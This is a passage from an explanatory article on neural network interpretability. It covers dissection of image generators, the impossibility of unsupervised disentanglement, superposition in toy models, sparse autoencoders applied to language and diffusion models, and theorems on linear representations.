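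To test that last claim, Bau and colleagues took a generator of church scenes and ranked the 512 units of one layer by how well they matched trees. Setting the top 20 to zero reduced the number of tree pixels by 53.3% over 10,000 pictures. Other objects stayed as they were, and walls and windows appeared where the trees had been. They infer that the generator computes parts of the scene that the finished picture does not show. Later layers may instead fill the gap with whatever usually belongs there.

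With doors they did the reverse and set the 20 units that best matched doors to a high value at one place in the picture. This easily produced a door on a building, especially over a window, and the door's size and style suited the scene. It almost never produced one on a tree or in the sky. So the effect of these units depends on what the rest of the network is computing, which the label "door unit" doesn't describe.

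The researchers looked for the units in the classifier whose removal most reduced its accuracy at recognizing one kind of scene. The four most important units for ski resorts matched snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing these four lowered the network's accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes from 81.4% to 64.0%, and removing the top 20 lowered it to 53.5%, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy over all 365 kinds of scene barely changed. When they kept only those 20 units and removed the other 492, accuracy for ski resorts was still 77.7%.

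By these numbers the classifier is, if anything, easier to read. Twenty units accounted for nearly all of its ability to recognise ski resorts, whereas almost half of the generator's tree pixels remained after its tree units were removed, and large windows often appeared while the window unit was inactive. But Bau and colleagues chose the classifier's units for their effect and the generator's for their match with a concept, and the networks also differ in design and training data. So the experiments don't show which kind of model is easier to read. A generator does have the practical advantage of producing a picture, in which researchers can see what a change did, including its side effects, while a classifier returns only a label.

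### Why unlabelled pictures do not fix the axes

Radford and colleagues found the glasses direction by sorting faces into those with glasses and those without. Other researchers hoped that a generative model could discover such properties without sorting and give each one its own axis, which they call a disentangled representation. A diagram in Europhysics News shows this with items that differ in colour, size and shape. Each feature in a disentangled representation responds to only one of these properties, while each feature in an entangled one responds to a mixture of all three.

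In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018), Locatello, Bauer and colleagues proved that no method can guarantee this from unlabelled pictures alone. They worked with variational autoencoders, in which an encoder compresses each picture into a short latent vector and a decoder reconstructs the picture from it. Training also pushes the latent vectors towards a fixed distribution, usually an independent Gaussian (a bell curve) for each coordinate.

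Suppose that z1 controls the size of a disc and z2 its brightness, and that each follows a Gaussian with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The probability density of a pair is proportional to

exp(−(z1² + z2²)/2),

which depends only on how far the point (z1, z2) lies from the origin. Now rotate the axes by 45 degrees:

u1 = (z1 + z2)/√2
u2 = (z2 − z1)/√2

A rotation does not change any point's distance from the origin, so u1 and u2 have exactly the same distribution as z1 and z2, and are also independent with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. A second decoder could rotate u1 and u2 back and then do whatever the first decoder does. Both decoders would produce the same pictures equally often, so someone who has only the pictures, however many, cannot tell which decoder made them. But in the second decoder, raising u1 by 1 while keeping u2 fixed raises both z1 and z2 by about 0.71, so the disc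 becomes larger and brighter at once.

A less symmetrical distribution does not solve this problem. If z1 and z2 were spread evenly over a square, for example, we could detect a rotation because it would tilt the square. But Locatello and colleagues proved that for any distribution with a density and at least two independent coordinates, there are infinitely many ways to recode the latent vector that preserve the distribution but make every new coordinate depend on every old one. For the square, we can stretch each coordinate until it follows a Gaussian, rotate, and squeeze the results back into the square.

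This difficulty arises because the decoder is nonlinear and can therefore undo almost any recoding. If each observation were instead a weighted sum of independent, non-Gaussian factors, the factors could be recovered, according to a classical result from the 1990s that Locatello and colleagues cite.

A proof about all possible data might not matter much for real data, so the researchers also ran a large experiment. They trained more than 12,000 models, combining six methods, six settings for each method, fifty random starting points and seven collections of simple pictures whose true factors they knew. The choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in disentanglement scores. Method and setting together explained 59%. The rest was due to the random starting point, and a model with a bad setting but a lucky starting point often scored higher than one with a good setting and an unlucky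 starting point.

The researchers found no way to pick out the good runs without labels. When they took settings that had scored well on one collection of pictures, applied them to another collection and judged the result by a different score, it matched or beat a randomly chosen model only 54.9% of the time. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), a longer version of the study, adds that a model can count as disentangled by one score but not by another.

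Locatello and colleagues conclude that the search needs extra information or assumptions. Suppose that each picture comes with a partner that differs only in brightness. Only one number changes between the partners on the original axes, but both change on the rotated axes. A method that looks for codes in which a single number changes will therefore select the original axes. Labels for size and brightness would identify those axes more directly. Video can also help, and the researchers cite a 2016 proof by Aapo Hyvärinen and Hiroshi Morioka about recovering hidden sources from signals that change over time.

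The theorem is about finding meaningful axes, which is a different task from reading a trained model. Anyone with the second decoder can vary u1 and watch the disc grow larger and brighter. If they already think in terms of size and brightness, they can then work out which combinations of u1 and u2 control each. This is the harmless kind of non-uniqueness, but the pictures alone do not establish that size and brightness are the right terms.

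### Two networks that draw the same skull

The two decoders for the disc are imaginary, but *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares real networks that produce the same picture but work very differently inside.

Each of their networks draws only one picture. It receives a point's position and distance from the centre, and returns the colour at that point. The researchers can therefore display any hidden unit's activation at every point as a picture, which shows everything the unit does. This makes the networks unusually easy to inspect, but they are very different from a model that generates millions of pictures.

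The first set of networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors looked at 15 pictures, picked the ones that interested them and received mutated offspring. The site's program started with small networks and occasionally added units and connections. One line of descent led to a picture of a skull. Kumar and colleagues rewrote the skull network in ordinary layers without changing what it computes. Then they gave the same layers random weights and trained them by gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting weights step by step to reduce the error, until the output looked identical.

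In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appears in an early layer and persists, and different units correspond to the overall shape, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. In the trained network, the hidden units show irregular patchworks, and the two sides match only in the output. When the researchers changed one weight at a time, one change to the Picbreeder network widened the mouth and another made the skull wink. Changes to the trained network distorted the skull in ways that had no obvious meaning.

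Kumar and colleagues call the second kind of organisation a fractured entangled representation. "Fractured" means the network handles one idea, such as symmetry, with several separate mechanisms. "Entangled" means things that ought to be independent affect each other, so that changing the hair colour in a picture, for example, also alters the trees in the background. They compare such a representation to computer code full of copied passages and special cases.

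The researchers think it unlikely that the trained network is just as orderly but on different axes, as with the rotated disc. The disorder remained when they looked at the activations along the main directions of variation instead of unit by unit, and when they changed many weights at once in random directions. Rotation is therefore a poor explanation, though these tests can't exclude every other way of recoding the activations.

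The disordered network is still readable in principle, since anyone can display each of its units completely. Its problem is like the telephone directory's, because an accurate account would have to list many separate mechanisms instead of stating the symmetry once.

### Whether the design or the training causes the disorder

Both skull networks have the same layers, and an orderly set of weights exists for them, so the layers do not make a network disordered. How the weights were found must matter, but gradient descent is not the only possible cause. In 2011, Brian Woolley and Kenneth Stanley set Picbreeder pictures as fixed targets and used Picbreeder's own evolutionary program to reproduce them. The resulting networks had many more units and connections than the originals. Kumar and colleagues take this as a hint that aiming at a single target may matter more than the algorithm.

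A network's design still affects what training finds. Picbreeder networks lack most of the possible connections, whereas ordinary training starts with all of them. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) kept the sparse wiring of a Picbreeder network, replaced its weights with random ones and trained it by gradient descent. Some of its hidden units became symmetrical. They also trained fully connected networks and repeatedly removed units that duplicated others, which in one case cut the number of weights from 5,477 to 343 and made the remaining units more regular.

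Do and colleagues measured order by changing each weight slightly and using a model that interprets images to check whether the picture still showed the same object. Three standard ways of removing weights scored zero on a skull, a butterfly and an apple, while their own method scored above zero on all three. The score peaked at a number of layers that varied by picture. The score depends on another model's output and only tests whether the object is still recognizable, so a weight that does almost nothing would pass.

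Changing what training rewards can help too. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) trained a second network to compress the activations of the first, and rewarded the first for activations that were easy to compress. When they used gradient descent to train a network to draw a butterfly, this reward made its hidden units follow the butterfly's symmetry much more closely. They also trained small transformers on division modulo 97, in which x divided by y is the whole number z below 97 for which z × y and x leave the same remainder when divided by 97. With the added reward, the median transformer needed about a twelfth as many training steps to solve problems outside its training set, although that figure doesn't include training the second network.

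Picbreeder's visitors may also have contributed less to the result than it seems. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) describes a new version of the website in which AI models chose the pictures. When the researchers changed single weights in the resulting skull network, the picture changed smoothly and mostly remained a skull. But no weight neatly controlled the eyes or the mouth, so this network fell between the two networks in the original study.

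Small networks of this kind can show that a good output does not guarantee an orderly internal representation, but they are poor evidence of how common disorder is in large models. If a network only ever has to draw one skull, the only benefit of capturing the skull's symmetry is a more compact representation. Kumar and colleagues accept that training on very many skulls might produce a unified representation, and leave that experiment to others. Much of the later work, including *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), still takes its examples of orderly representations from Picbreeder.

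For large models, Kumar and colleagues rely mostly on inconsistent behaviour as evidence. An image generator that OpenAI released in March 2025 drew a man with an extra thumb every time they asked, but failed every time with an ape. They suggest that it has separate procedures for the two kinds of hand. It may instead have learned from far fewer pictures of apes' hands, and outputs alone can't distinguish these explanations.

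### Edits in diffusion and flow models

Researchers can study the inner workings of large image generators by changing their activations. Most are now diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in steps, or flow models, which learn how to move each point from noise towards a picture. Many models of both types are transformers that treat small patches of the picture as tokens.

Several groups have trained sparse autoencoders on image-generating models, to rewrite their activations as sums of a few learned directions. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) describes a method that changes features in Stable Diffusion's text encoder. If such an edit works, it shows that the text encoding has usable directions, but not that the network that generates the image has them too.

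In *D-Scope*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained 150 sparse autoencoders on the drawing networks of two fast generators, SANA-Sprint and Nitro-1-PixArt. For each feature, they collected the 64 image patches that activated it most and summarised them with SigLIP 2, a separate model that places pictures and text in one embedding space. To turn a dress red, they subtracted the embedding of "dress" from that of "red dress" and picked the feature whose patches best matched the difference. Then they added that feature's direction to the activations, but only at the positions that make up the dress.

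They tested this on 1,000 cases covering 100 changes of colour, material, texture, appearance or shape. They used SigLIP 2 to score how much better the edited region matched the request, and a second measure to track how much the rest of the picture changed. For comparison, they also tried rewriting the prompt and using a direction computed from the difference between the activations for the original and rewritten prompts. The table gives the averages, with both measures multiplied by 1,000.

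| Edit | SANA-Sprint: gain in region | SANA-Sprint: change elsewhere | Nitro: gain in region | Nitro: change elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewritten prompt | 37.9 | 393 | 36.4 | 290 |
| Direction from both prompts | 38.8 | 147 | 29.0 | 60 |
| One feature, best autoencoder | 33.4 | 166 | 22.6 | about 55 |

A single feature achieved 86% of the computed direction's gain in SANA-Sprint and 78% in Nitro. This is good evidence that the generators contain directions people can find by description and use. Subtracting "dress" raised the average gain across autoencoders from 21.8 to 30.6 in SANA-Sprint, but helped much less in Nitro.

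These figures somewhat overstate how well the edits work. For every case, Xu and colleagues tried several strengths and reported the one with the highest gain, which a user would not know in advance. They also used SigLIP 2 both to select the features and to score the results, so a feature that matches SigLIP 2's representation of "red dress" has an advantage. The average gain also does not show how many individual edits failed.

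The edits also changed the picture outside the chosen region. In SANA-Sprint, changing one feature disturbed the rest of the picture slightly more than the computed direction did, even though the researchers intervened only inside that region. With one feature, doubling the strength almost doubled the change outside the region but brought no further gain. Xu and colleagues suggest that the patches show what activates a feature, while the side effects depend on what its direction adds to the network, which is much like the difference between a filter and a pattern.

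An autoencoder can also be accurate without being useful. One of the autoencoders trained on Nitro reproduced 99.97% of the variation in the activations, but only 1.5% of its features were active in a sample of 256,000 image tokens. Only 0.5% of the features that the researchers checked were active in enough pictures to collect the 64 patches, so they had almost no evidence of what the rest represent.

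## 2022 to 2024: superposition and sparse dictionaries in transformers

Xu and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on image generators, using a method from research on language models, where attempts to interpret single units had mostly failed. Anthropic's *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components* describes a unit in a small language model that is active for academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a website) and Korean text. Researchers call such units polysemantic. Image classifiers also have them, such as the unit for dog noses and metal poles, but units with one clear meaning seem to be rare in large language models.

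This is puzzling, because a layer's nonlinear function should favour the units' own axes. One explanation is that a model has to represent more features than it has units. If a hundred features have to fit into forty units, some units must help represent several.

### A toy network with too many features

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, tested this explanation on networks small enough to understand completely. The input is a list x of n numbers, each of which counts as one feature. A feature is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network has to squeeze the list into a vector h with only m numbers and then reconstruct it:

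h = W · x
x′ = relu(Wᵀ · h + b)

Each column of W is the direction that the network gives to one feature. Wᵀ is the same matrix with its rows and columns swapped, so the second line takes the dot product of h with each feature's direction, adds a constant, and applies the ReLU. Training minimises the loss

L = sum of I_i · (x_i − x′_i)² over all features and examples,

where I_i is an importance that the researchers assigned to feature i.

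With five features and two dimensions, the number of features the network stored depended on how sparse they were. When the features were rarely zero, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and ignored the rest. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon. Storing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition.

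The smallest case has two features and one dimension. Suppose the network gives them the directions 1 and −1, with b at zero. The input (0.8, 0) becomes h = 0.8. Multiplying by the two directions gives (0.8, −0.8), and the ReLU turns this into (0.8, 0), which is correct. The input (0, 0.6) also comes back correctly. But (0.8, 0.6) becomes h = 0.2, and the network returns (0.2, 0). The network can recover either feature alone, but not both at once. If each is active 5% of the time, independently of the other, both are active in one example out of 400, and the network does much better than if it had ignored one of them. If each is active 80% of the time, both are active in 64% of examples.

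Without the ReLU, the trick fails even when only one feature is active, because the network would return (0.8, −0.8). Elhage and colleagues show that the loss of a purely linear network behaves like

sum of I_i · (1 − |W_i|²)² + sum of I_j · (W_i · W_j)² over all pairs i ≠ j.

The left-hand sum is the loss from leaving features out, and the right-hand sum is the loss from interference between features that are not perpendicular. In the smallest case, with equal importances, the loss is 1 + 0 = 1 when storing one feature and 0 + 2 = 2 when storing both. Storing more features than there are dimensions therefore never lowers a linear network's loss. With the ReLU and only one feature active, negative interference adds no loss, so the loss from storing both falls to zero.

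In m dimensions, at most m directions can all be perpendicular to one another, but the number that can be nearly perpendicular grows exponentially with m.

### Pairs, triangles and pentagons

To see how features share space, Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions. They measured the fraction of a dimension that each feature gets:

D_i = |W_i|² / sum of (Ŵ_i · W_j)² over all j,

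where Ŵ_i is W_i scaled to a length of 1. For two opposite directions this is 1 / (1 + 1) = 1/2. They expected the fractions to change smoothly with sparsity, but the values clustered at a few numbers, each of which belongs to a regular arrangement.

| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions | Share per feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
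| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism (a cube with one face twisted by 45 degrees) | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

Many of these arrangements also solve the old physics problem of placing electrons on a sphere so that they repel each other as little as possible. Separate groups of features occupy perpendicular subspaces, so a feature in one triangle does not interfere with those in another.

When features were not independent, the network reduced interference by giving perpendicular directions to features that usually occurred together and opposite directions to features that never did. In a network with ten dimensions and two sets of ten features, where the features in a set always occurred together, each set got ten almost perpendicular directions. A reader who looked only at inputs from one set would find no superposition. Elhage and colleagues warn that looking at only some inputs is not enough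 to support claims about safety, which have to hold for every input.

The researchers also suspect that the geometry is partly a peculiarity of their toy network, and they say it is very unclear what carries over to real networks. Their experiment shows that training can produce superposition when features are sparse and outnumber the network's dimensions. Because the researchers built the task on the assumptions that features are sparse and that they are directions, the experiment cannot show that either is true of a language model's features.

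This network has no nonlinear function in its hidden layer, so it can't be used to study single units. Elhage and colleagues trained another, with 40 hidden ReLU units, to compute the absolute values of 100 features. Each unit responded to one feature when the features were dense, and to many when each feature was active only once in a thousand examples. At intermediate sparsity, a unit often had a large weight for one feature and small weights for several others. Its strongest activations would all come from the main feature, while its weaker ones would come from a mixture. If real units are like this, someone who looks only at the examples that activate a unit most will wrongly think it has a single meaning.

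### When a sum can be taken apart

A network that stores features in superposition adds up their directions, and a reader has to recover the features from the total. The triangle is a good test case. Let a, b and c be three directions of length 1 in a plane, 120 degrees apart:

a = (1, 0), b = (−0.50, 0.87), c = (−0.50, −0.87).

They add up to zero, so we can add the same amount t of each to any vector without changing it. The vector a is therefore also

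(1 + t)a + tb + tc

for every number t. With t = 1 it is 2a + b + c, and with t = −1 it is −b − c. The vector alone does not determine which features are present, as Saba argued about sums in general.

Now suppose we also know that the vector arose from at most one active feature. Every value of t still fits the arithmetic, but any value other than zero makes at least two features active, so the only remaining answer is a.

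If two features can be active at once, the ambiguity returns, because a + b is the same point as −c. It disappears again if feature strengths cannot be negative, as with ReLU outputs. The three directions then divide the plane into three wedges, and a point inside a wedge can be written in only one way as a combination of at most two features.

In general, if every set of 2k directions is linearly independent, no vector has more than one decomposition with at most k active features, whether their strengths are positive or negative. If a vector had two such decompositions, subtracting one from the other would give a weighted sum of at most 2k directions that equals zero. Since these directions are independent, all the weights in that sum must be zero, so the two decompositions are the same. In the plane, any two of the three directions are independent but all three together are not, so the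 guarantee holds only for k = 1.

A unique answer may still be hard to find. Choosing 5 active features out of 1,000 allows more than eight trillion combinations. In 2006, mathematicians in a field called compressed sensing found a way to avoid trying them all, which is to look for the decomposition whose strengths have the smallest sum of absolute values. For the vector a, this sum is |1 + t| + 2|t|, which is 1 at t = 0, 2 at t = −1 and 4 at t = 1. The minimum is at t = 0, the sparse answer. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) restates the main theorem. For m features with at most k active, there are sets of directions in a constant times k · log(m/k) dimensions for which this method always recovers the features exactly.

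All this assumes that the reader has the dictionary, the list of directions that can occur. Nobody has one for a language model, so researchers must learn it from many activations. In the plane, if only one feature is active at a time, the activations lie on three rays from the origin, and anyone who plots enough of them can see where the rays point. The rotated axes of Locatello and colleagues are less of a problem here because rotating three rays changes how they look, while a round cloud of points looks the same after a rotation.

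Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, argue that real networks meet these conditions. They cite proofs that, under certain assumptions, a network trained to classify represents the underlying causes of its data up to a linear transformation. If those causes are also sparse, compressed sensing can recover them, apart from their order. To illustrate, they passed pictures of an elephant, a pink ball, and both together through an image model. The vector for the combined picture was close to the sum of the other two. Ten further examples supported this, while the raw pixels did not show the same pattern. The sample is small, and the proofs assume a perfectly trained network in which every underlying cause matters to the task.

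### How a sparse autoencoder works

By 2022 Elhage and colleagues had proposed learning a dictionary for a trained language model, but they expected it to be difficult because nobody knew how many features to look for, and the dictionary might have to be a thousand times larger than the layer. Sparse autoencoders made the task manageable by computing a single weighted sum per feature instead of searching for the best decomposition.

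1. *Encoder.* The autoencoder takes an activation vector h from the language model and computes f = relu(E · h + e). The matrix E has one row per dictionary entry, usually many more rows than h has numbers. Each number in f is the strength of one feature.
2. *Sparsity.* Most of the numbers in f should be zero. One way to achieve this is to penalise their total. Another is to keep only the largest few and set the others to zero.
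3. *Decoder.* The autoencoder rebuilds the activation as ĥ = D · f + d. Each column of D is one direction in the dictionary, so ĥ is a weighted sum of the directions whose features are active.
4. *Loss.* With a penalty, training minimises |h − ĥ|² + λ · (sum of the numbers in f), where λ sets how much sparsity matters compared with accuracy.

Training uses no labels. The directions in D need a fixed length, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty to almost zero by making the strengths tiny and the directions very long.

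Suppose an autoencoder has learned the directions a, b and c, and uses them in both the encoder and the decoder, with no constants. For h = 0.9a, the encoder's weighted sums are 0.9, −0.45 and −0.45. The ReLU leaves (0.9, 0, 0), and the decoder returns 0.9a exactly. For h = a + b, the sums are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. The autoencoder activates the right two features, but at half their true strength, because a and b interfere. A quick encoder like this one can therefore get the strengths wrong even when the decomposition is unique.

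The penalty causes a smaller error, in which the autoencoder underestimates every active feature. If λ is 0.2, the value of f that minimises (0.9 − f)² + 0.2f is 0.8, not 0.9, because lowering f slightly reduces the penalty by more than it increases the squared error.

An autoencoder will produce a dictionary even for activations that are not sums of a few directions. A low loss shows that the dictionary can reconstruct the activations, but the network may not use the dictionary's features in its computation.

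### Features in language models

Researchers tried to make embeddings readable by making them sparse before transformers existed. Klindt and colleagues describe two studies that tested this idea for word embeddings on people. Volunteers saw several words that scored highly on one coordinate, plus one that did not belong, and had to pick out the word that did not belong. In a 2012 study, they succeeded 46% of the time with ordinary coordinates and 92% with sparse ones. In a 2015 study, the figures were 57% and 71%.

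Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, applied a sparse autoencoder to a one-layer transformer and extracted more than 4,000 features from the activations of 512 units. A person who scored features and units without knowing which were which found the features much easier to interpret. The researchers also rated interpretability automatically, using one language model to write a short description of each feature and another to try to predict from the description when the feature would be active. Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, also used automatic ratings and found that features from sparse autoencoders were easier to interpret than directions from other methods.

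In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) studied Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model far more complex than a single-layer transformer. They trained three autoencoders on the residual stream halfway through the model, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. Anthropic lists features for San Francisco, the chemist Rosalind Franklin, lithium, immunology and function calls in computer code. A feature for the Golden Gate Bridge responded to the bridge's name in English, Japanese, Chinese and Greek, and to pictures of it. Other features were more abstract, such as one for sycophantic praise.

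The researchers examined some features by hand and used automatic methods to check whether most of the others were interpretable. They also changed features and watched what the model did. For the version the company called Golden Gate Claude, they strengthened the bridge feature, and the model's answers began to focus on the bridge.

This intervention is better evidence than a list of matching texts. A direction might be active for texts about the bridge without affecting the output, but this one changed the output as expected from its label. However, the experiment used an artificially high strength, so it does not establish what the feature does at ordinary strengths.

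That gap matters because most activations are weak. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), a critical review, points out that when the feature is active, the text usually has nothing to do with the bridge. The label fits only the strongest activations. The toy network's units showed a similar pattern, with strong activations that came from one feature and weak ones that were mixed. Sparse autoencoders were supposed to remove such mixtures.

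Weak activations might be harmless noise, but one side in the discussion of the review argued that they matter if later parts of the model use them. For example, another feature might be computed from the bridge feature and a feature for positive sentiment. Someone who understands only the strong bridge activations could not explain what happens when the bridge feature is weakly active and the sentiment is positive. One suggestion was to ignore activations below about half the maximum. That would make the labels more accurate but might leave many words without a labelled feature. Later tests found further failures of sparse autoencoders, including some on tasks where simpler methods do well.

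### Why transformers favour directions

The design of transformers encourages features to be directions, though nothing about neural networks in general requires it. Each layer adds vectors to the residual stream, and each later layer starts by taking weighted sums of the stream's entries. If "France" is a direction in the stream, a unit in the next layer can respond to it in a single step. Elhage and colleagues argue that a model that stored "France" in a more complicated form would need additional layers to extract it. The weights are also the same for every text, so a unit cannot detect "France" along one direction when the text mentions Paris and along another when it mentions Marseille.

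Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) turned this argument into a theorem in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*. They call a feature communicable if it occurs in several contexts and a fixed weighted sum gives its value in all of them. Let w be the weights and h the model's vector for a text. If the feature has the same value in two texts, the two vectors h lie on one hyperplane and can differ only in directions perpendicular to w. Saurez and colleagues conclude that everything relevant to the feature lies in a subspace that is the same for all texts.

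This proof depends mostly on its definition, which assumes that a weighted sum can read the feature. Sceptics of the linear representation hypothesis doubt exactly that assumption. The theorem also provides a filter for reading the feature, not the pattern that the feature adds to h. Suppose w is (1, 0) and h is (3, 4). We could split h into a relevant part (3, 0) and a remainder (0, 4), or into a relevant part (3, 1) and a remainder (0, 3). In both cases, weighting by w gives 3 for the relevant part and 0 for the remainder. The proof treats the split as unique, but it is unique only if we require the relevant part to lie along w.

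Their experiment gives better evidence on whether the design matters. They trained small transformers on division modulo 97, but replaced the final weighted sums with a small nonlinear network. In a typical run, this network gave the right answer about 95% of the time, while a linear probe trained on the same vectors was right about 20% of the time. Guessing would be right about 1% of the time, so the probe could read some of the information, but most of it was in a form the probe could not use. In other runs, the model arranged the numbers in a circle, and the linear probe succeeded too. A transformer can therefore work without linearly readable answers if its last step doesn't require them.

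In an ordinary transformer, the last step requires linear representations, because it computes one weighted sum for each token in the vocabulary. The requirement is weaker in earlier layers, because an MLP can combine several weighted sums nonlinearly before passing on the result. Saurez and colleagues also acknowledge that their theorem may not hold for features that affect only the attention scores, because those scores come from multiplying vectors together.

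They also predicted that if a feature keeps the same direction in every context, the model's vector for the word "France" should indicate the direction of the France feature. To test this, they took the vectors for several country names and subtracted their average, to remove what all countries have in common. Then, without any training, they classified descriptions such as "the country of the Eiffel Tower" by which country's vector had the largest dot product with the description's vector.

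| Task | Classes | LLaMA3-8B | GPT2-Small | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Languages | 6 | 89% | 88% | 17% |
| Animals | 6 | 84% | 25% | 17% |
| Countries | 5 | 83% | 38% | 20% |
| Emotions | 6 | 52% | 17% | 17% |

The results for LLaMA3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, are good evidence that names and descriptions often share a direction. But each figure comes from the single best attention head, one of the parallel units in an attention layer, and finding that head requires labelled examples. The failures of GPT2-Small, a much smaller model with the same linear design, also count against the word "necessity", because they show that the design alone does not guarantee that a name and its descriptions share a direction. GPT2-Small may fail because it does not recognise many of the descriptions.

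Sparse autoencoders gave some independent support. Saurez and colleagues trained them on descriptions only, not on class names. They compared the 32 features most active for a class name with the 32 most often active for its descriptions. The two lists shared 23 features for fish and 15 for mammals. Some of these features may be common to all animals.

### How many features a layer can hold

Even if every feature is a direction, a weighted sum may not recover its strength accurately. Garg and colleagues therefore distinguish linear representation, where a layer's vector is a sum of feature directions, from linear accessibility, where a fixed weighted sum recovers each feature's strength to within some error ε. They then ask how many dimensions a layer needs for m features, of which at most k are active at once.

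Suppose every direction has length 1 and every strength is at most 1. If we read a feature by taking the dot product with its own direction, each other active feature adds an error of up to μ, the largest overlap between two directions. With k active features, the total error is less than kμ, so it stays below ε if μ is ε/k. Random directions have overlaps this small if there are about (k²/ε²) · log m dimensions, so for a fixed ε, about k² · log m dimensions are enough.

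Using different weights to read features than to write them does not help much. Garg and colleagues prove that any linear method needs at least about (k²/log k) · log(m/k) dimensions. They show that in a smaller space, some feature must overlap with so many others that the overlaps can add up to an error larger than ε. Adding a constant and a nonlinear function such as ReLU to each feature's weighted sum does not significantly change this limit.

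The table below gives the values of these formulas for a million features. It omits constant factors and the effect of ε, so only the comparison between rows is meaningful.

| Features active at once | Enough for nonlinear reading | Needed for linear reading | Enough for linear reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 115 | 500 | 1,382 |
| 20 | 216 | 1,445 | 5,526 |

Doubling the number of active features almost doubles the space needed for nonlinear reading and roughly triples or quadruples the space needed for linear reading. Doubling the total number of features from one million to two million raises the values in the last column by only about 5%. A layer can therefore hold a very large dictionary in a form the next layer can read, as long as few entries are active at a time.

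A layer could therefore contain features that are directions, and that a slow nonlinear method could recover exactly, but that no linear probe could read reliably. Real layers may or may not contain such features. These bounds guarantee a small error for every possible combination of features, including the worst, but in ordinary text some of the interference is positive and some negative, so much of it should cancel out. If the signs are random, the typical error grows only with the square root of k, so the required space grows roughly in proportion to k.

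Garg and colleagues also show that a feature's pattern, the direction that represents it, can be almost perpendicular to its filter, the weights that read it. The patterns of different features can also be almost parallel. The model can still separate the features if each filter is nearly perpendicular to the patterns of all the other features, so a small angle between two dictionary entries doesn't prove that the model fails to separate them. Both cases disappear if all the filters and patterns have length 1, because each feature's filter and pattern must then nearly coincide.

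### Calculating without unpacking

Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, prove that a model does not have to unpack its features into separate units before computing with them. A reader therefore cannot count on finding a stage where each feature has its own unit.

The main task Hänni and colleagues study is to compute, for every pair of m features, whether both are on. The obvious way uses one unit per pair, such as relu(x1 + x2 − 1), which is 1 if both features are on and 0 otherwise. A thousand features would need 499,500 units, each with a clear meaning. Hänni and colleagues instead connect each unit to a random set of features, with weights of 1 and a constant of −1, so that it responds when at least two features in its set are on.

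A unit connected to features 3, 8 and 20 gives the same output whichever two of them are on. Suppose ten units are connected to both 3 and 8, and only one of these is also connected to 20. If 3 and 8 are on, all ten units respond and their average is 1. If 8 and 20 are on instead, only one responds and the average is 0.1. A weighted sum of polysemantic units can therefore indicate, with little error, whether 3 and 8 are both on. When few features are on at once, the number of units needed grows much more slowly than the number of feature pairs, even if the inputs are themselves in superposition.

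This result shows that units that look meaningless can contribute to a readable calculation. But Hänni and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently wide, untrained layer with random weights very probably contains the same pairwise answers in linearly readable form. If a probe can read "3 and 8" from a layer, that is therefore no evidence that training put it there or that the model uses it.

They also show that even when a hyperplane separates the inputs with a feature from those without it, the gap between the two groups may be too narrow for the next layer to use the feature well. An MLP may then be unable to compute even whether two features are both present. A probe that only has to classify inputs correctly therefore needs less separation than the rest of the network does.

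### Whether another design would be easier to read

Some writers object to blaming matrices for any of these difficulties, arguing that weight matrices are the most readable form of connectionism anyone has built. Brains use spikes whose timing matters, and billions of cells firing at different moments are harder to trace than layers that compute in a fixed order. Measuring the strength of even one connection can be a major task in an analogue chip or living tissue. Anthropic points out that researchers can record every unit in an artificial network at once, silence or stimulate any of them, and test any input they like.

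On this view, language models are hard to interpret because what they have learned is complicated. A system that predicts all kinds of human writing has to represent chess, chemistry, gossip and grammar, and any other system that predicted it equally well would be just as complicated. Proponents add that decades of work on hand-built alternatives produced nothing comparable.

The comparison with brains is convincing, but it only ranks the designs we know. A model can be easier to read than a brain and still be very hard to read. The failure of earlier alternatives is also weak evidence about designs that nobody has tried. One critic imagines a version of ChatGPT that skilled programmers wrote by hand, with a chess engine for chess, a rhyme checker for poems, and a list of facts where editing one line could move penguins from Antarctica to Canada. It would hold as much knowledge as the real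 model and contain an enormous amount of code, but each part would have a label. Nobody knows how to build such a program, so the example shows only that broad knowledge and unlabelled parts are separate problems.

Superposition is a stronger objection, because it makes a network harder to read without adding to what the network has learned. In the toy experiments, features of the same kind either had their own dimensions or shared them, depending on how many dimensions were available and how often the features occurred. Elhage and colleagues could remove superposition from their toy networks by penalising hidden activations, but this raised the loss. They expected a similar method to work for language models but to make them perform much worse for their size.

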